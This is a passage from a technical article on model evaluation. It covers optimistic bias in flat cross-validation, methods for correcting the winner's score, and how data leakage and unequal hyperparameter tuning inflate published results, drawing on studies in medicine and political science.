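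Random choices would agree 33% of the time among three algorithms and 8% among 12. When the procedures disagreed, the two algorithms they chose usually performed so similarly that the choice made little difference. Comparing algorithms still helped somewhat. The performance loss from using random forest every time, without comparing algorithms, exceeded the threshold by an average of 0.2 points, though the interval for that figure reached down to zero.

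The agreement rates are probably less exact than they look. An appendix that changes only the definition of the threshold gives 80% and 71% for the two accuracy comparisons, yet that change can't affect which algorithm either procedure picks. Averaging also favours a finding of equivalence, because gains and losses on different splits of one dataset can cancel. Another appendix treats every split separately and still gives a median gain of −0.1 points, but most of those gains are exactly zero because the two procedures agree so often. A median near zero is compatible with the flat choice being much worse on a few datasets.

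Wainer and Cawley's 115 datasets provide limited evidence about small tables. When they repeated the analysis on the 32 datasets with at least 2,000 rows, agreement rose to 80% among the top three and 71% among all 12. They did not report agreement separately for the smallest datasets, where flat cross-validation has the largest bias and a wrong choice seems most likely.

### Choosing a winner and ranking the rest

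Wainer and Cawley limit their conclusion to people who want one good model for one problem. It doesn't cover a scientist who wants to show that one algorithm beats another, because the two procedures rank the algorithms differently. These are the five with the best average ranks under flat cross-validation:

| Algorithm | Hyperparameters | Average rank, nested | Average rank, flat |
|---|---|---|---|
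| Random forest | 2 | 3.4 | 4.0 |
| SVM, radial kernel | 2 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| Gradient boosting | 3 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Neural network | 2 | 4.8 | 4.1 |
| Ensemble of nearest-neighbour classifiers | 3 | 5.3 | 4.2 |

Random forest ranks first by nested scores, but gradient boosting ranks first by flat scores. Wainer and Cawley suspect that gradient boosting gained from its extra hyperparameter, which gave the search more opportunity to overfit. The other rankings fit this explanation, since the only two of the 12 algorithms with three hyperparameters, gradient boosting and the nearest-neighbour ensemble, improved the most under flat scoring, by about one rank each.

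*A bias correction for the minimum error rate in cross-validation* (Tibshirani and Tibshirani, 2009) reports a simulation in which flat scores, averaged over 100 datasets, ranked five classifiers in the same order as their true errors but misstated the gaps between them. Each dataset had 40 rows and 1,000 features, 100 of which carried some signal. Shrunken centroids seemed to beat a linear SVM by 3.6 points, with errors of 10.6% and 14.2%, but the true errors were 13.6% and 13.8%. Shrunken centroids would still have been a good choice, though it would have been wrong to report a clear win over the SVM. Tibshirani and Tibshirani warn that comparing cross-validation errors between models can mislead for this reason.

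Wainer and Cawley are also less confident about algorithms that have many hyperparameters, or whose numbers of hyperparameters differ widely. They cite the kernel with a separate width for every feature, which looked better in tuning than on test data. XGBoost, a popular gradient-boosting program, has many more hyperparameters than the algorithms they tested, so they say their results only partly support current AutoML practice.

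### Correcting the score without nesting

A team that chooses by flat cross-validation still needs a believable score for the winner. It can't subtract a fixed amount from the best score, because the optimism depends on how noisy and how similar the candidates are. General theory gives only a loose upper bound. For 50 equally noisy candidates whose scores are not negatively correlated, *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (2026) shows that the optimism is at most 6.9 standard errors, about three times the 2.25 expected when scores are independent and normal. Several methods instead estimate the optimism from results the search has already produced.

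Tibshirani and Tibshirani treat each fold as a small dataset with its own lucky winner:

1. Run flat cross-validation and keep the error of every setting in every fold.
2. Find the setting with the lowest average error, $\hat\theta$.
3. In each fold, find the lowest error that any setting achieved there, and subtract it from the error of $\hat\theta$ in that fold.
4. Average these differences and add the result to the cross-validation error of $\hat\theta$.

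With $e_k(\theta)$ for the error of setting $\theta$ in fold $k$, and equal folds, the corrected error is

$$\mathrm{CV}(\hat\theta) + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[e_k(\hat\theta) - \min_\theta e_k(\theta)\right].$$

They tested the correction on gene-expression data from 128 tissue samples, using half for training and half for testing. The lowest cross-validation error was 4.7%. The correction raised this estimate by 2.7 percentage points to 7.4%, close to the test error of 8%.

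The method needs folds large enough to give a meaningful error rate. In the simulations with 40 rows, ten folds left four rows in each, and the corrected error of a nearest-neighbour classifier on pure noise was 57.7%, when the true error was 50%. With five folds, the corrected error was 52.4%. Tsamardinos and colleagues point out that if each fold holds one row and the search is wide, some setting will usually predict that row correctly, so the lowest error in every fold is zero and the correction doubles the error. If the selected setting had an error of 70% on a problem with several classes, its corrected error would be 140%.

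Bernau, Augustin and Boulesteix (2011), in *Correcting the optimally selected resampling-based error rate*, use the chance that each candidate would have won:

1. Split the data at random into training and test rows 100 times, and score every candidate on the same splits.
2. Average each candidate's errors over the splits.
3. Estimate how much these averages would vary from one dataset to another, and how strongly they are correlated.
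4. Treat the averages as normally distributed and calculate each candidate's probability $\hat P_k$ of having the lowest error.
5. Report the average of the candidates' errors $e_k$, weighted by those probabilities: $\sum_k \hat P_k\, e_k$.

The result always lies between the lowest and highest candidate errors, whereas nested cross-validation and the fold-by-fold correction can give estimates outside that range. If all the candidates are nearly identical, the correction is close to zero, as it should be.

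Bernau and colleagues compared the methods on four gene-expression datasets with 38 to 102 samples, using both the real labels and random ones. The results for two of the datasets, when the choice was among seven classifiers, show the main pattern:

| Data | Lowest error | Weighted average | Nested | Tibshirani and Tibshirani |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colon, real labels | 14.2% | 16.3% | 16.4% | 18.2% |
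| Prostate, real labels | 8.3% | 9.2% | 9.7% | 11.1% |
| Colon, random labels | 44.0% | 46.2% | 49.2% | 53.2% |
| Prostate, random labels | 46.3% | 47.9% | 50.4% | 53.5% |

The weighted average stayed close to the nested estimate with real labels, but with random labels, where the true error is 50%, it removed less than half of the optimism. One likely reason is that the weights come from the same lucky scores that need correcting. Tsamardinos and colleagues also cite a later independent study in which the weighted estimates fluctuated and sometimes overcorrected.

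### Resampling the predictions

Tsamardinos and colleagues proposed a correction that repeats the selection many times without training anything new. They call it bootstrap bias corrected cross-validation, or BBC-CV. A bootstrap sample is a set of rows drawn at random with replacement, so some rows appear several times and others not at all. For the 200 patients and 50 settings of the hospital study, the method runs like this:

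1. Run flat cross-validation and save every left-out prediction in a table with 200 rows and 50 columns, one column per setting.
2. Draw 200 rows from this table with replacement. On average, about 126 different patients appear in the draw and 74 don't.
3. Find the setting with the best score on the drawn rows.
4. Score that setting on the patients who weren't drawn.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 about 1,000 times and report the average score from step 4.

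The middle 95% of those scores also serves as a confidence interval, and the final model is still the winner of the flat search. To cover the choice among all eight classifiers, with 50 settings each, the team would save a table with 400 columns. This would take 2,001 fits, including the final model, compared with 12,006 for nested cross-validation. Neither method can undo the leakage from using all 200 patients to choose the ten columns.

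In simulations with 20 to 1,000 rows and 50 to 2,000 configurations, the flat score was up to 17 points too high. Nested cross-validation was almost unbiased. BBC-CV was slightly pessimistic. Its estimates were on average 1.3 points further from the truth than those of nested cross-validation, and at worst 3.4 points further, with 20 rows. Tsamardinos and colleagues then drew 1,060 small samples from nine real datasets and tried 610 configurations on each sample. The flat AUC was too high for samples of up to 100 rows, and its bias shrank towards zero as the samples grew to 500. BBC-CV and nested cross-validation both had low bias, though the results varied between datasets.

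The same experiments support a stronger argument against nesting, that the computing time could be used to find a better model. Repeating flat cross-validation ten times on different random folds takes about as much computing time as one nested run with ten folds. With 40 or more rows, choosing by the average over ten repeats gave better models than a nested run on most of the datasets. Nesting improves the performance estimate but doesn't reduce the noise in the final search.

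### Later tests

Paraschakis, Castellani and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Interval Estimation of Predictive Performance in the Context of AutoML*, tested nine ways of putting a 95% lower bound on the selected model's AUC. They used 11 real datasets with 50 or 500 training rows and searched over 766 configurations. Such a bound should lie below the true AUC at least 95% of the time. BBC-CV's bound did so in 92% to 100% of runs, depending on the dataset. Bootstrapping only the selected model's predictions, which ignores the search, gave a bound that did so in just 28% to 44% of runs with 50 training rows.

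One competing method, from *Post-Selection Confidence Bounds for Prediction Performance* (Rink and Brannath, 2022), adjusts its bounds for the number of models evaluated. It did well with 500 rows, but with 50 rows its bound held in only 19% of runs on one credit dataset.

Valid bounds on small samples are wide. With 50 rows, the BBC-CV bound lay 0.13 to 0.24 below the true AUC on four of the five datasets. Paraschakis and colleagues caution that the method is justified only when the list of configurations is fixed in advance. Many AutoML tools use earlier results to decide which configurations to try next, and nobody knows how much bias that adds. Three of the four authors work for JADBio, the company whose software ran the searches, and one of them, Tsamardinos, helped invent BBC-CV.

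*SOTA or Luck?* (2026) tested similar corrections on leaderboards for large language models. Choosing the winner on half of the questions and scoring it on the other half, over 200 random splits, left an average bias of 0.06 percentage points. A bootstrap that draws fewer questions than the benchmark contains left 0.21 points, but its typical error for a single winner was slightly smaller (1.55 points against 1.64) because its corrections varied less.

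Corrected scores can also measure different things. *Does a Developed Comorbidity Index Really Add Value?* (2026) compares bootstrap and nested cross-validation intervals for an index picked as the best of several. Its bootstrap intervals describe the index the researchers selected, while the nested ones describe the average result of repeating the selection on new data.

### The score to publish

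Demircioğlu (2026), in *Measuring the optimistic bias of cross-validation in radiomics*, points out that Wainer and Cawley tested only datasets with more rows than features. Radiomics often derives far more measurements from medical images than there are patients. One public dataset has 11,165 features for 187 cases. Chance patterns are easier to find in such data, and Demircioğlu cites earlier studies suggesting that flat scores in radiomics are very likely to be too high.

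Inflation in the flat cross-validation score is a reason not to publish it, but a weaker reason not to use it to choose a model, because an inflated AUC doesn't show that a different model would have done better on new patients.

The inflation can matter even when a study compares few options. *Confounder-Matched Deep Learning on Cardiac CT* describes a model that detects a congenital heart defect from scans. Its AUC was 0.829 on the original single split and 0.811 with repeated flat cross-validation. It fell to 0.787 when the researchers moved the choice among 15 combinations of model components into an inner loop. They had made some earlier design choices outside that loop, so even 0.787 may be slightly high.

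Wainer and Cawley defend flat cross-validation only as a way to choose a model, and they describe its performance estimate as optimistically biased. Tsamardinos and colleagues advise practitioners to give up nested cross-validation, but they say that nobody should report the winner's uncorrected score as the performance of the final model. By these standards, the hospital team could have tuned all eight classifiers equally, picked the winner by flat cross-validation and installed it, but it should not have reported the winner's uncorrected score in the abstract.

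## The case that data leakage does more damage than tuning

Both sides of the debate over nested cross-validation assume that left-out rows can influence the model only through tuning. In the invented hospital study, those rows had also influenced the imputation and the choice of columns, which nesting can't undo. On this view, steps taken before the split cause the largest errors in published work, while tuning usually inflates the performance estimate by only a few points.

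Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, define leakage as a spurious relationship between the features and the outcome that arises from the way researchers collected, sampled or processed their data. New cases don't show the relationship, so a model that relies on it does worse on them. They divide leakage into three groups, with eight types in all:

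- **No clean separation of training and test data.** The researchers have no test set, preprocess the training and test rows together, select features on both, or leave duplicates on both sides of the split.
- **Illegitimate features.** The model uses a column that it shouldn't have at prediction time, such as a proxy for the outcome.
- **A test set from the wrong distribution.** The test rows predate the training rows, depend on them (for instance because they come from the same patients), or don't represent the population in the claim.

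Whether the third group counts as leakage depends on what a paper claims its score shows. *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification* (2024) describes ordinary cross-validation as a way to estimate accuracy on new patients from the same source, but as highly overoptimistic about accuracy at a new hospital.

Most of these faults come from doing the right steps in the wrong order:

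| Fault | Wrong order | Right order |
|---|---|---|
| No held-out data | Fit on all rows, then score on the same rows | Leave rows out, fit on the rest, then score on the rows left out |
| Feature selection | Rank columns by their link with the outcome in all rows, then split | Split, then rank the columns afresh in each training portion |
| Oversampling (adding artificial rows of the rarer class) | Add rows until the classes balance, then split | Split, then add rows to the training portion only |
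| Imputation and scaling | Compute fill-in values, means and spreads from all rows, then split | Split, compute them from the training portion, then apply them to the left-out rows |
| Duplicates and repeated patients | Assign single rows to folds | Delete copies, then assign whole patients to folds |
| Proxies for the outcome | Train on every column, then ask what the columns mean | Remove columns that nobody could know at prediction time, then train |

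Having no held-out data is the crudest of these faults. In *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size*, Vabalas, Gowen and colleagues (2019) illustrate it with ten points of pure noise, each with two features. They trained one SVM on all ten points and another on eight, then tested both on the two points the second SVM had not seen. Over 1,000 repetitions, the first was right 81% of the time and the second 50%.

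### Choosing columns before the split

Ranking columns uses the outcomes, so it is part of modelling even though it can look like preparation. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (Sharma, 2026) recounts Ambroise and McLachlan's 2002 finding that choosing genes with all the samples before estimating the error severely biases the estimate.

To see how the bias arises, suppose that all 30 columns of the hospital table are independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, and that each class has 100 patients. The averages of the two classes will differ slightly by chance in each column, and this gap has a variance of $v = 1/100 + 1/100 = 0.02$ across the columns. If the team keeps the columns with the largest gaps over all 200 patients, the 40 patients in a left-out fold will on average show the same gaps, because their data contributed to those gaps. If the team instead ranks the columns using only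 the other 160 patients, the average gap in the left-out fold is zero.

Take a simple classifier that assigns each patient to the class with the nearer average. With $k$ selected columns and $F$ folds, its cross-validated accuracy on noise is approximately

$$\Phi\left(\frac{(a-1)\sqrt{k v}}{2\sqrt{a + 1/(F-1)}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function and $a$ is the average squared gap of the selected columns divided by $v$. Without selection, $a$ is 1 and the accuracy is 50%. For the ten largest gaps out of 30, $a$ is about 2.45, and five-fold cross-validation gives 58%.

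The leak therefore adds about eight points in the hospital study if the columns are worthless. The earlier formula for the best of several scores gives a gain of 3.6 points from choosing among 50 equally useless settings if the correlation between their scores is 0.8. Both faults let the outcomes of the scoring rows influence a choice, but there are far more sets of columns to choose from, about 30 million if ten are picked out of 30. The sets also differ more, because noise columns are unrelated to one another, while neighbouring settings mostly make the same mistakes.

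The gap between the damage from leakage and from tuning widens when there are more features than samples. On Varma and Simon's noise data, with 40 samples and 6,000 features, tuning alone made the estimated error 8 to 12 points too low. Picking the ten best features once on all 40 samples, instead of again in every loop, would have given an accuracy of about 94% under ten-fold cross-validation, according to the formula for the simple classifier. This is 44 points above the true accuracy of 50%.

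### Separating feature selection from tuning

Vabalas and colleagues measured the effects of data leakage and tuning separately. They generated noise data with 50 features, two equal classes and between 20 and 1,000 samples, so that any unbiased accuracy estimate would be about 50%. One pipeline combined an SVM with a selection method that repeatedly drops the least useful feature. The other used a *t*-test to select the ten features that differed most between the classes, then fitted a logistic regression. The hyperparameter search covered 49 combinations of two hyperparameters for the SVM and 20 settings for the logistic regression.

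They ran each pipeline 50 times at every sample size under five validation schemes:

| Scheme | Feature selection | Tuning | Result on noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train/test split | training rows only | training rows only | near 50% |
| Nested cross-validation | inside each outer fold | inside each outer fold | near 50% |
| "K-fold" | all rows | all rows | well above 50%, even with 1,000 samples |
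| Partly nested, selection outside | all rows | inside each outer fold | above 50% at every sample size |
| Partly nested, tuning outside | inside each outer fold | all rows | above 50% at 56% of sample sizes for the SVM, 2% for logistic regression |

The percentages in the last row give the share of sample sizes at which average accuracy was significantly above 50%, not how far above it was. At the usual 5% threshold, a few significant results would appear by chance, so the 2% for logistic regression is no evidence of bias. Tuning the SVM on all rows did cause a bias, but its accuracy was still close to 50%.

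In their "K-fold" scheme, Vabalas and colleagues selected features and tuned on all the rows before making the folds. Its bias therefore combines both faults and can't show how misleading flat cross-validation is when only tuning is done outside the loop. Barnard (2026), in *RobustModelMaker*, cites the study as evidence that simple cross-validation inflates accuracy more as the hyperparameter search grows. Larger grids did raise the K-fold accuracy of the SVM, but not of logistic regression, and both models used features selected on all the rows.

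The formula for the simple classifier suggests how much of the K-fold bias could come from feature selection alone. Choosing ten features out of 50 gives an accuracy of about 65% with 100 samples and 55% with 1,000. Vabalas and colleagues caution that their pipelines relied heavily on feature selection, and that tuning could matter more in studies that use little or no feature selection.

### Artificial patients

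Many medical tables contain far more healthy patients than sick ones, and researchers often balance them by oversampling. The best-known method, SMOTE (synthetic minority oversampling technique), takes a row $x_i$ from the rarer class and one of its nearest neighbours $x_j$ in the same class, and creates a new row at a random point between them:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x_i + u\,(x_j - x_i), \qquad 0 \le u \le 1.$$

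If a researcher applies SMOTE before splitting, $x_i$ may end up in the test set while $x_{\text{new}}$, a similar point with the same label, stays in training. Vandewiele, Dehaene and colleagues (2020), in *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data*, tested this on 10,000 rows of random numbers with random labels, 10% of them positive. The AUC on the "held-out" rows was 0.95 when they applied SMOTE before the split and 0.48 when they applied it after.

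They suspected that the same mistake explained a series of remarkable results in predicting preterm birth. A public database holds 300 recordings of electrical activity in the uterus, each from a different pregnancy. Of these pregnancies, 262 ended at term and 38 ended early. Balancing the classes requires adding 224 artificial preterm cases, about six for every real one. If the data are split into training and test sets afterwards, about 85% of the preterm cases in the test data are artificial.

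Vandewiele and colleagues rebuilt 11 studies that had used oversampling. Seven had published AUCs between 0.89 and 0.99, and the other four had published accuracies between 83% and 97%. The rebuilt pipelines came close to these figures only when the researchers oversampled before splitting the data. When they oversampled only the training folds, the AUCs of all 11 fell to between 0.47 and 0.62. Oversampling the training folds still raised the AUC by 2 to 11 points compared with no oversampling.

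In one of the original papers, *Prediction of Preterm Deliveries from EHG Signals Using Machine Learning*, Fergus, Cheung and colleagues (2013) reported that before oversampling no AUC exceeded 0.61 and most of their classifiers didn't detect a single preterm birth. After oversampling, they reported an AUC of 0.92. Vandewiele and colleagues' corrected figure for that study is 0.61.

The recordings may still be useful despite the low corrected figures. Vandewiele and colleagues had to guess some missing details, though as favourably as they could, and they didn't try to find a better model. *Combination of Feature Selection and Resampling Methods to Predict Preterm Birth* repeats their criticism of early oversampling, yet reports an AUC of 0.945 without resampling the final training data. Its features came from a genetic algorithm, which tries many subsets and recombines the best, so the figure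 is credible only if that search didn't use the rows on which the model was scored.

A large table doesn't prevent this leak. Iacobescu and colleagues (2024) reported that a k-nearest-neighbours classifier detected heart disease with 99% accuracy in a US health survey. They had oversampled all 306,939 respondents before splitting, and had also removed rows that disagreed with their neighbours. Eltawil, Byham-Gray and colleagues (2026), in their *Comment on Iacobescu et al. Evaluating Binary Classifiers for Cardiovascular Disease Prediction*, rebuilt the analysis in both orders:

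| Classifier | Published | Rebuilt, resampling first | Rebuilt, splitting first |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-nearest neighbours | 99% | 92% | 77% |
| Gradient boosting | 95% | 95% | 87% |
| Random forest | 94% | 95% | 84% |
| Logistic regression | 88% | 85% | 68% |

The published winner falls to third place, though it was already behind the two tree-based methods when Eltawil and colleagues used the leaky order. The drops in accuracy also overstate the leak's effect. Only about 8% of the respondents had heart disease, so a classifier that calls everybody healthy scores about 92% on an untouched test set. Resampling before the split made the test set more balanced and removed some of its difficult cases, so the last two columns don't measure performance on the same kind of data.

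### Filling in missing values

Political scientists have used machine learning to predict civil wars from features such as national income and type of government. Kapoor and Narayanan checked 12 papers that shared their data and code and found leakage in four. These were the only four that claimed complex models were better than logistic regression.

The most damaging leak came from the way Muchlinski and colleagues (2016) filled in missing values. It happened in four steps:

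1. The researchers combined the training and test rows and ran an imputation program based on random forests.
2. They included the outcome, whether a war began, among the columns that the program used to estimate missing values.
3. In the test rows, the program therefore chose values that fitted the known outcome, following patterns in the training data.
4. The prediction model could then partly recover the outcome from those values.

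More than 95% of the values in the test set were missing, and 70 of its 90 columns were completely empty. Nearly everything the model "knew" about the test cases therefore came from a program that had access to the answers. Colaresi and Mahmood (2017) and Wang (2019) later reused the filled-in training data from that paper. Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the imputation in all three studies:

| Study | Best complex model, published | Best logistic regression, published | Best complex model, corrected | Best logistic regression, corrected |
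|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muchlinski and colleagues | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Colaresi and Mahmood | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Wang | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.81 |

*(AUC.)*

The leak favoured the complex models because the imputed values for peaceful years were concentrated in narrow ranges. A random forest can learn that a value between two limits means peace, while a logistic regression with one coefficient per feature can only raise or lower the predicted risk steadily as the value increases.

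Kapoor and Narayanan also simulated the effect with one feature and 2,000 rows. They deleted a growing share of the feature's values, filled them in by running the same program on the training and test rows together, and trained a random forest. Its apparent accuracy rose as more data went missing, although deleting values should have made prediction harder. With complete data, the best possible classifier would be right about 69% of the time.

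The corrected figure of 0.64 for Muchlinski and colleagues doesn't isolate the effect of the leak, because Kapoor and Narayanan also had to switch programs. The original program can't fill a column that is empty in every row, so they used one that learned from the training rows alone. They also doubt that any score should be based on a test set with 95% of its values missing. That test set contained only 19 wars among 896 rows, so the order of the corrected models is uncertain too. The comparison with Wang's study is more convincing because it uses 116 wars and a dataset with 17% of its values missing. In that comparison, the best complex model's lead over logistic regression shrank from 0.14 to 0.01, and it disappeared when Kapoor and Narayanan trained on earlier years and tested on later ones.

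### Columns that contain the answer

The fourth civil-war paper, by Kaufman, Kraft and Sen (2019), had a leak that changing the folds could not have fixed. They predicted whether a country was at war in a given year, and their features included other databases' counts of ongoing civil wars. Their best model, AdaBoost (which combines many simple trees), was right 99.0% of the time, against 98.7% for logistic regression. They compared both with a rule that always predicts peace, which was right 86.1% of the time.

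Kapoor and Narayanan removed the proxies and replaced features that a war could affect, such as population and national income, with the previous year's values. AdaBoost then scored 97.4% and logistic regression 97.2%, both slightly below the 97.5% achieved by predicting the previous year's outcome. Even apart from the leak, a weak baseline had made high accuracy on an easy task look impressive.

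Finding proxies takes knowledge of the subject. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a study that predicted high blood pressure using a column that recorded whether the patient took drugs for it. In the hospital table, a count of outpatient visits during the month after discharge would raise the same problem, because nobody has that number on the day the patient goes home. A model that used such a column would get a high and very stable score in nested cross-validation.

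### Copies and repeated patients

Duplicate rows can put the same case in both the training and test sets, so a flexible model may be tested on cases it has memorised. Some of the most popular teaching datasets contain such duplicates. In *Typical Angina, Reversed*, Pattabhi (2026) compared widely used copies of a heart-disease dataset from the 1980s. The most downloaded copy, with 386,000 downloads from the data-sharing site Kaggle, has 1,025 rows but only 302 different patients from the original Cleveland file.

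A patient in that copy appears 3.4 times on average. If a patient appears three times and a researcher splits the rows at random into five folds, a left-out row has a 96% chance of having at least one duplicate in the training data. A nearest-neighbour classifier with $k = 1$ can then classify the row correctly by finding its duplicate. Scores from this file are therefore weak evidence of how a model would perform on new patients, and neither nested cross-validation nor a random held-out test set corrects them.

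The original Cleveland file doesn't have this problem. *A comparative performance analysis of ensemble learning and regularized neural networks* used a 303-row version and found one pair of identical rows. Excluding one of them barely changed the leading models' results. Two papers that used "the heart-disease data" may therefore have very different amounts of leakage. A reader can sometimes detect this from the row count alone.

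Duplicates also affected published work on predicting which metabolic pathways a molecule belongs to. *A cautionary tale about properly vetting datasets used in supervised learning* estimates that they inflated precision, recall and F1 by roughly 10% in several papers. Merging public sources can introduce duplicates accidentally, since two collections may draw on the same records. *REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards for science based on machine learning, warns about such merged "Frankenstein datasets".

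Repeated measurements of one person are harder to spot than exact copies, because the rows differ. Eltawil and colleagues cite a study of brain scans in which splitting the data by image rather than by patient raised the apparent diagnostic accuracy by 30–50%, because scans of the same brain were in both training and test data. Deleting exact copies doesn't prevent this, so the researcher needs a patient identifier to keep all of a patient's rows in the same fold.

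### Leaks that change little

REFORMS counts scaling the columns before splitting the data as leakage, because the training data then contain information about the test features. Measurements suggest that this often makes no practical difference, so a researcher who made only this mistake could reasonably object to being grouped with the cases above.

Sharma compared five leaks on eight tables of 150 to 6,366 rows. Two of the tables were synthetic. He trained logistic regression, nearest neighbours and a random forest without any tuning, and paired every leaky run with a clean run on the same split:

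| Leak | Average inflation of AUC, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Target encoding on all rows | 2.42 | 0.62 to 4.89 |
| Feature selection on all rows | 1.93 | 0.63 to 3.39 |
| Copies of 20% of the test rows in training | 1.52 | 0.40 to 2.80 |
| Scaling on all rows | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.03 |
| Median imputation on all rows | −0.11 | −0.28 to 0.02 |

Target encoding replaces a category, such as a hospital ward, with the average outcome of its members. On a ward with five patients, each patient's own outcome makes up about a fifth of that average, so the encoded value leaks some of what the model is meant to predict. Sharma tested this leak with a category unrelated to the outcome. For logistic regression, it inflated AUC by 5.9 points with about two rows per category and by 0.6 points with 50.

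The two harmless steps don't use the outcomes. A column's median hardly changes when 50 test rows are added to 150 training rows, and it contains no information about who is sick. Muchlinski and colleagues' imputation used the outcomes directly and had to fill in nearly the whole test set. A reader who finds only "we imputed missing values before splitting" in a methods section can't tell which kind of imputation was used.

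Sharma's averages probably understate how much the harmful leaks can inflate AUC. Five of his eight tables had a clean AUC above 0.95, which left little room for inflation. On the 6,366-row table, where the clean AUC was 0.70, target encoding added 9.8 points. The inflation also depended on the model. Copied rows raised AUC by 2.6 points for the random forest and 0.7 for logistic regression, while feature selection on all rows raised the random forest's AUC less than any other model's. A leak can therefore change the ranking of the models as well as their scores.

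Preprocessing steps that ignore the outcome are not always safe either. Sharma cites work by Moscovich and Rosset, who showed that rescaling, grouping rare categories and dropping columns with little variation can all bias cross-validation, in either direction. Fitting these steps inside each fold requires no extra data and very little computing time, so there is hardly ever a reason to fit them before splitting the data.

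Even direct contamination sometimes barely changes a score. *From benchmark to user* examines a program that detects problems in photographs of the mouth. Of its 1,500 test images, 259 had a near-duplicate in the training data, but excluding them raised the detection score only from 0.771 to 0.772. The program scored 0.660 on the duplicated images, so they may have been difficult enough to hide any benefit from the copies. By contrast, *An empirical comparison of deep CNN architectures for heart sound classification* reports that several models reached 100% accuracy until the researchers removed the duplicates.

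Only some leaks, therefore, do more damage than tuning. In Hassanat and Altarawneh's experiment, choosing the best of seven untuned classifiers added 2.5 points to balanced accuracy, and Sharma's three harmful leaks added about as much to AUC. The errors of 30 points or more came from steps that gave the model the test outcomes almost directly, or that searched thousands of columns with a few dozen rows. The hospital team's choice of columns is a good reason to rerun the whole analysis, but its scaling and median imputation would be poor reasons to reject its 84% result.

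## The case that unequal tuning decides who wins

A comparison can mislead even when every score in it is correct. Suppose the hospital team fixes its data leaks, collects data from new patients as a test set and scores each model on it once. If the team spent a week tuning gradient boosting but ran logistic regression at the software's default settings, the comparison would still unfairly favor gradient boosting, even though both test scores are unbiased. Critics of published benchmarks suspect that many reported wins arise this way, because the people who run a comparison often care about one of the models in it.

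### A four-point lead that falls to one

Assume that the new test set is so large that chance plays no part, and that the team eventually scores both models with and without tuning. These invented accuracies give four possible leads for gradient boosting:

| | Logistic regression, default (76%) | Logistic regression, tuned (79%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting, default (77%) | +1 | −2 |
| Gradient boosting, tuned (80%) | +4 | +1 |

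A paper that tuned only gradient boosting would report a lead of four points. With $F$ for the favoured model, $B$ for the baseline and $a$ for accuracy, that lead splits into two parts:

$$a_F^{\text{tuned}} - a_B^{\text{default}} = \left(a_F^{\text{tuned}} - a_B^{\text{tuned}}\right) + \left(a_B^{\text{tuned}} - a_B^{\text{default}}\right).$$

Three points of the four-point lead over logistic regression exist because logistic regression was not tuned, and only one point remains when both models are tuned. Adding test patients would measure the four-point lead more precisely, but neither that nor nested cross-validation would remove the three points due to unequal tuning.

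The claimed advantage is inflated, even though none of the four accuracies is too high. The 80% is a fair estimate for the tuned gradient boosting model, but the 76% understates what logistic regression can do. A clean test set corrects for the luck of picking the best of 50 settings, but not for the real improvement that tuning gave to only one model.

A gain of three points from tuning is realistic, since Wright and colleagues gained 4.4 on their heart data.

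### Tuning that readers can't see

Readers can at least see the unequal tuning when a methods section states that the baselines were left at default settings. Sauer (2025), in *Optimistic bias in the evaluation of statistical methods*, treats this favouritism as leakage that happens before any result exists, because researchers already expect the tuned model to win when they decide which model to tune. Other forms of unequal effort are harder to detect.

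A paper can truthfully state that it tuned every model even if the search budget was 500 configurations for one and five for another. Equal budgets can also be unfair, because a penalised logistic regression may have one hyperparameter that matters and a boosted-tree program may have half a dozen. In a study of resource needs in palliative care, *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* (Sauer, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2024) used 30 configurations per hyperparameter, which gave 60 for a search over two hyperparameters and 210 for a search over seven. The search ranges matter too, because 200 configurations from the wrong region won't include a good one.

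Preprocessing offers even more room for unreported tuning. Sauer and colleagues' list of preprocessing hyperparameters includes whether to take logarithms, how to fill in missing values and where to cut off outliers. Researchers who try three ways of handling outliers and keep the best have tuned their pipeline by hand, though they often don't think of it as tuning. If they do this only for their favourite model, they give that model extra attempts that won't appear in any table of search budgets.

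The palliative-care data covered 1,449 phases of home care, and the task was to predict the average cost per day with a small decision tree. Sauer and colleagues imitated an inexperienced analyst who leaves the tree's own settings at their defaults but experiments with the preparation of the data:

1. Try four ways of combining 17 symptom and care items into one score, and keep the one with the lowest error.
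2. Do the same for two versions of the age column and two versions of a column on how well the patient functions.
3. Do the same for four rules on cost outliers and four rules on items that staff marked "cannot assess".

This takes only 16 attempts. The analyst judges each one by its error on the rows that trained the tree, which is quick but bad practice. Sauer and colleagues repeated the exercise on 50 random halves of the data and checked each final tree on the other half.

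With one common tree algorithm, the analyst would have reported a typical $R^2$ (the share of the variation in cost that the model explains) of 0.18 or 0.23, depending on the sample size. Researchers in Australia and the UK had published similar models with values of 0.17 and 0.27, which readers generally considered usable. On new rows, the median $R^2$ was at most 0.074 in every setting of the experiment. With 362 training rows, the analyst's figure was too high by a median of 0.25.

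Most of that error came from scoring the tree on its training rows, since the figure was already 0.18 too high without any tuning. Hand-tuning added about 0.07. When Sauer and colleagues scored the tuned trees by ordinary cross-validation, the median excess was at most 0.02. The experiment shows that informal tuning can badly distort a score computed on training rows, but it is weak evidence that a few preprocessing trials do much harm under cross-validation. It also did not include a rival model. In a comparison, if only one model receives a hidden gain, even a small one, the measured difference between the models is biased by the full amount of that gain.

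### Choosing the contest after seeing the results

Researchers can also favour a model without changing its settings, by choosing which datasets and scores to report. Sauer measured the scope for this in earlier work under the name Nießl. Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues (2021), in *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options*, took an existing comparison of 13 methods for predicting cancer survival on 18 datasets and reanalysed its results in every combination of these choices:

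- **Datasets:** all 18, or one of eight subsets defined by features such as the number of patients (nine options).
- **Performance measure:** one that also judges the predicted probabilities, or one that judges only how well the model ranks patients by risk (two options).
- **Failed runs:** four ways of filling in a score when a method crashed.
- **Summary:** four ways of turning the scores on separate datasets into one ranking.

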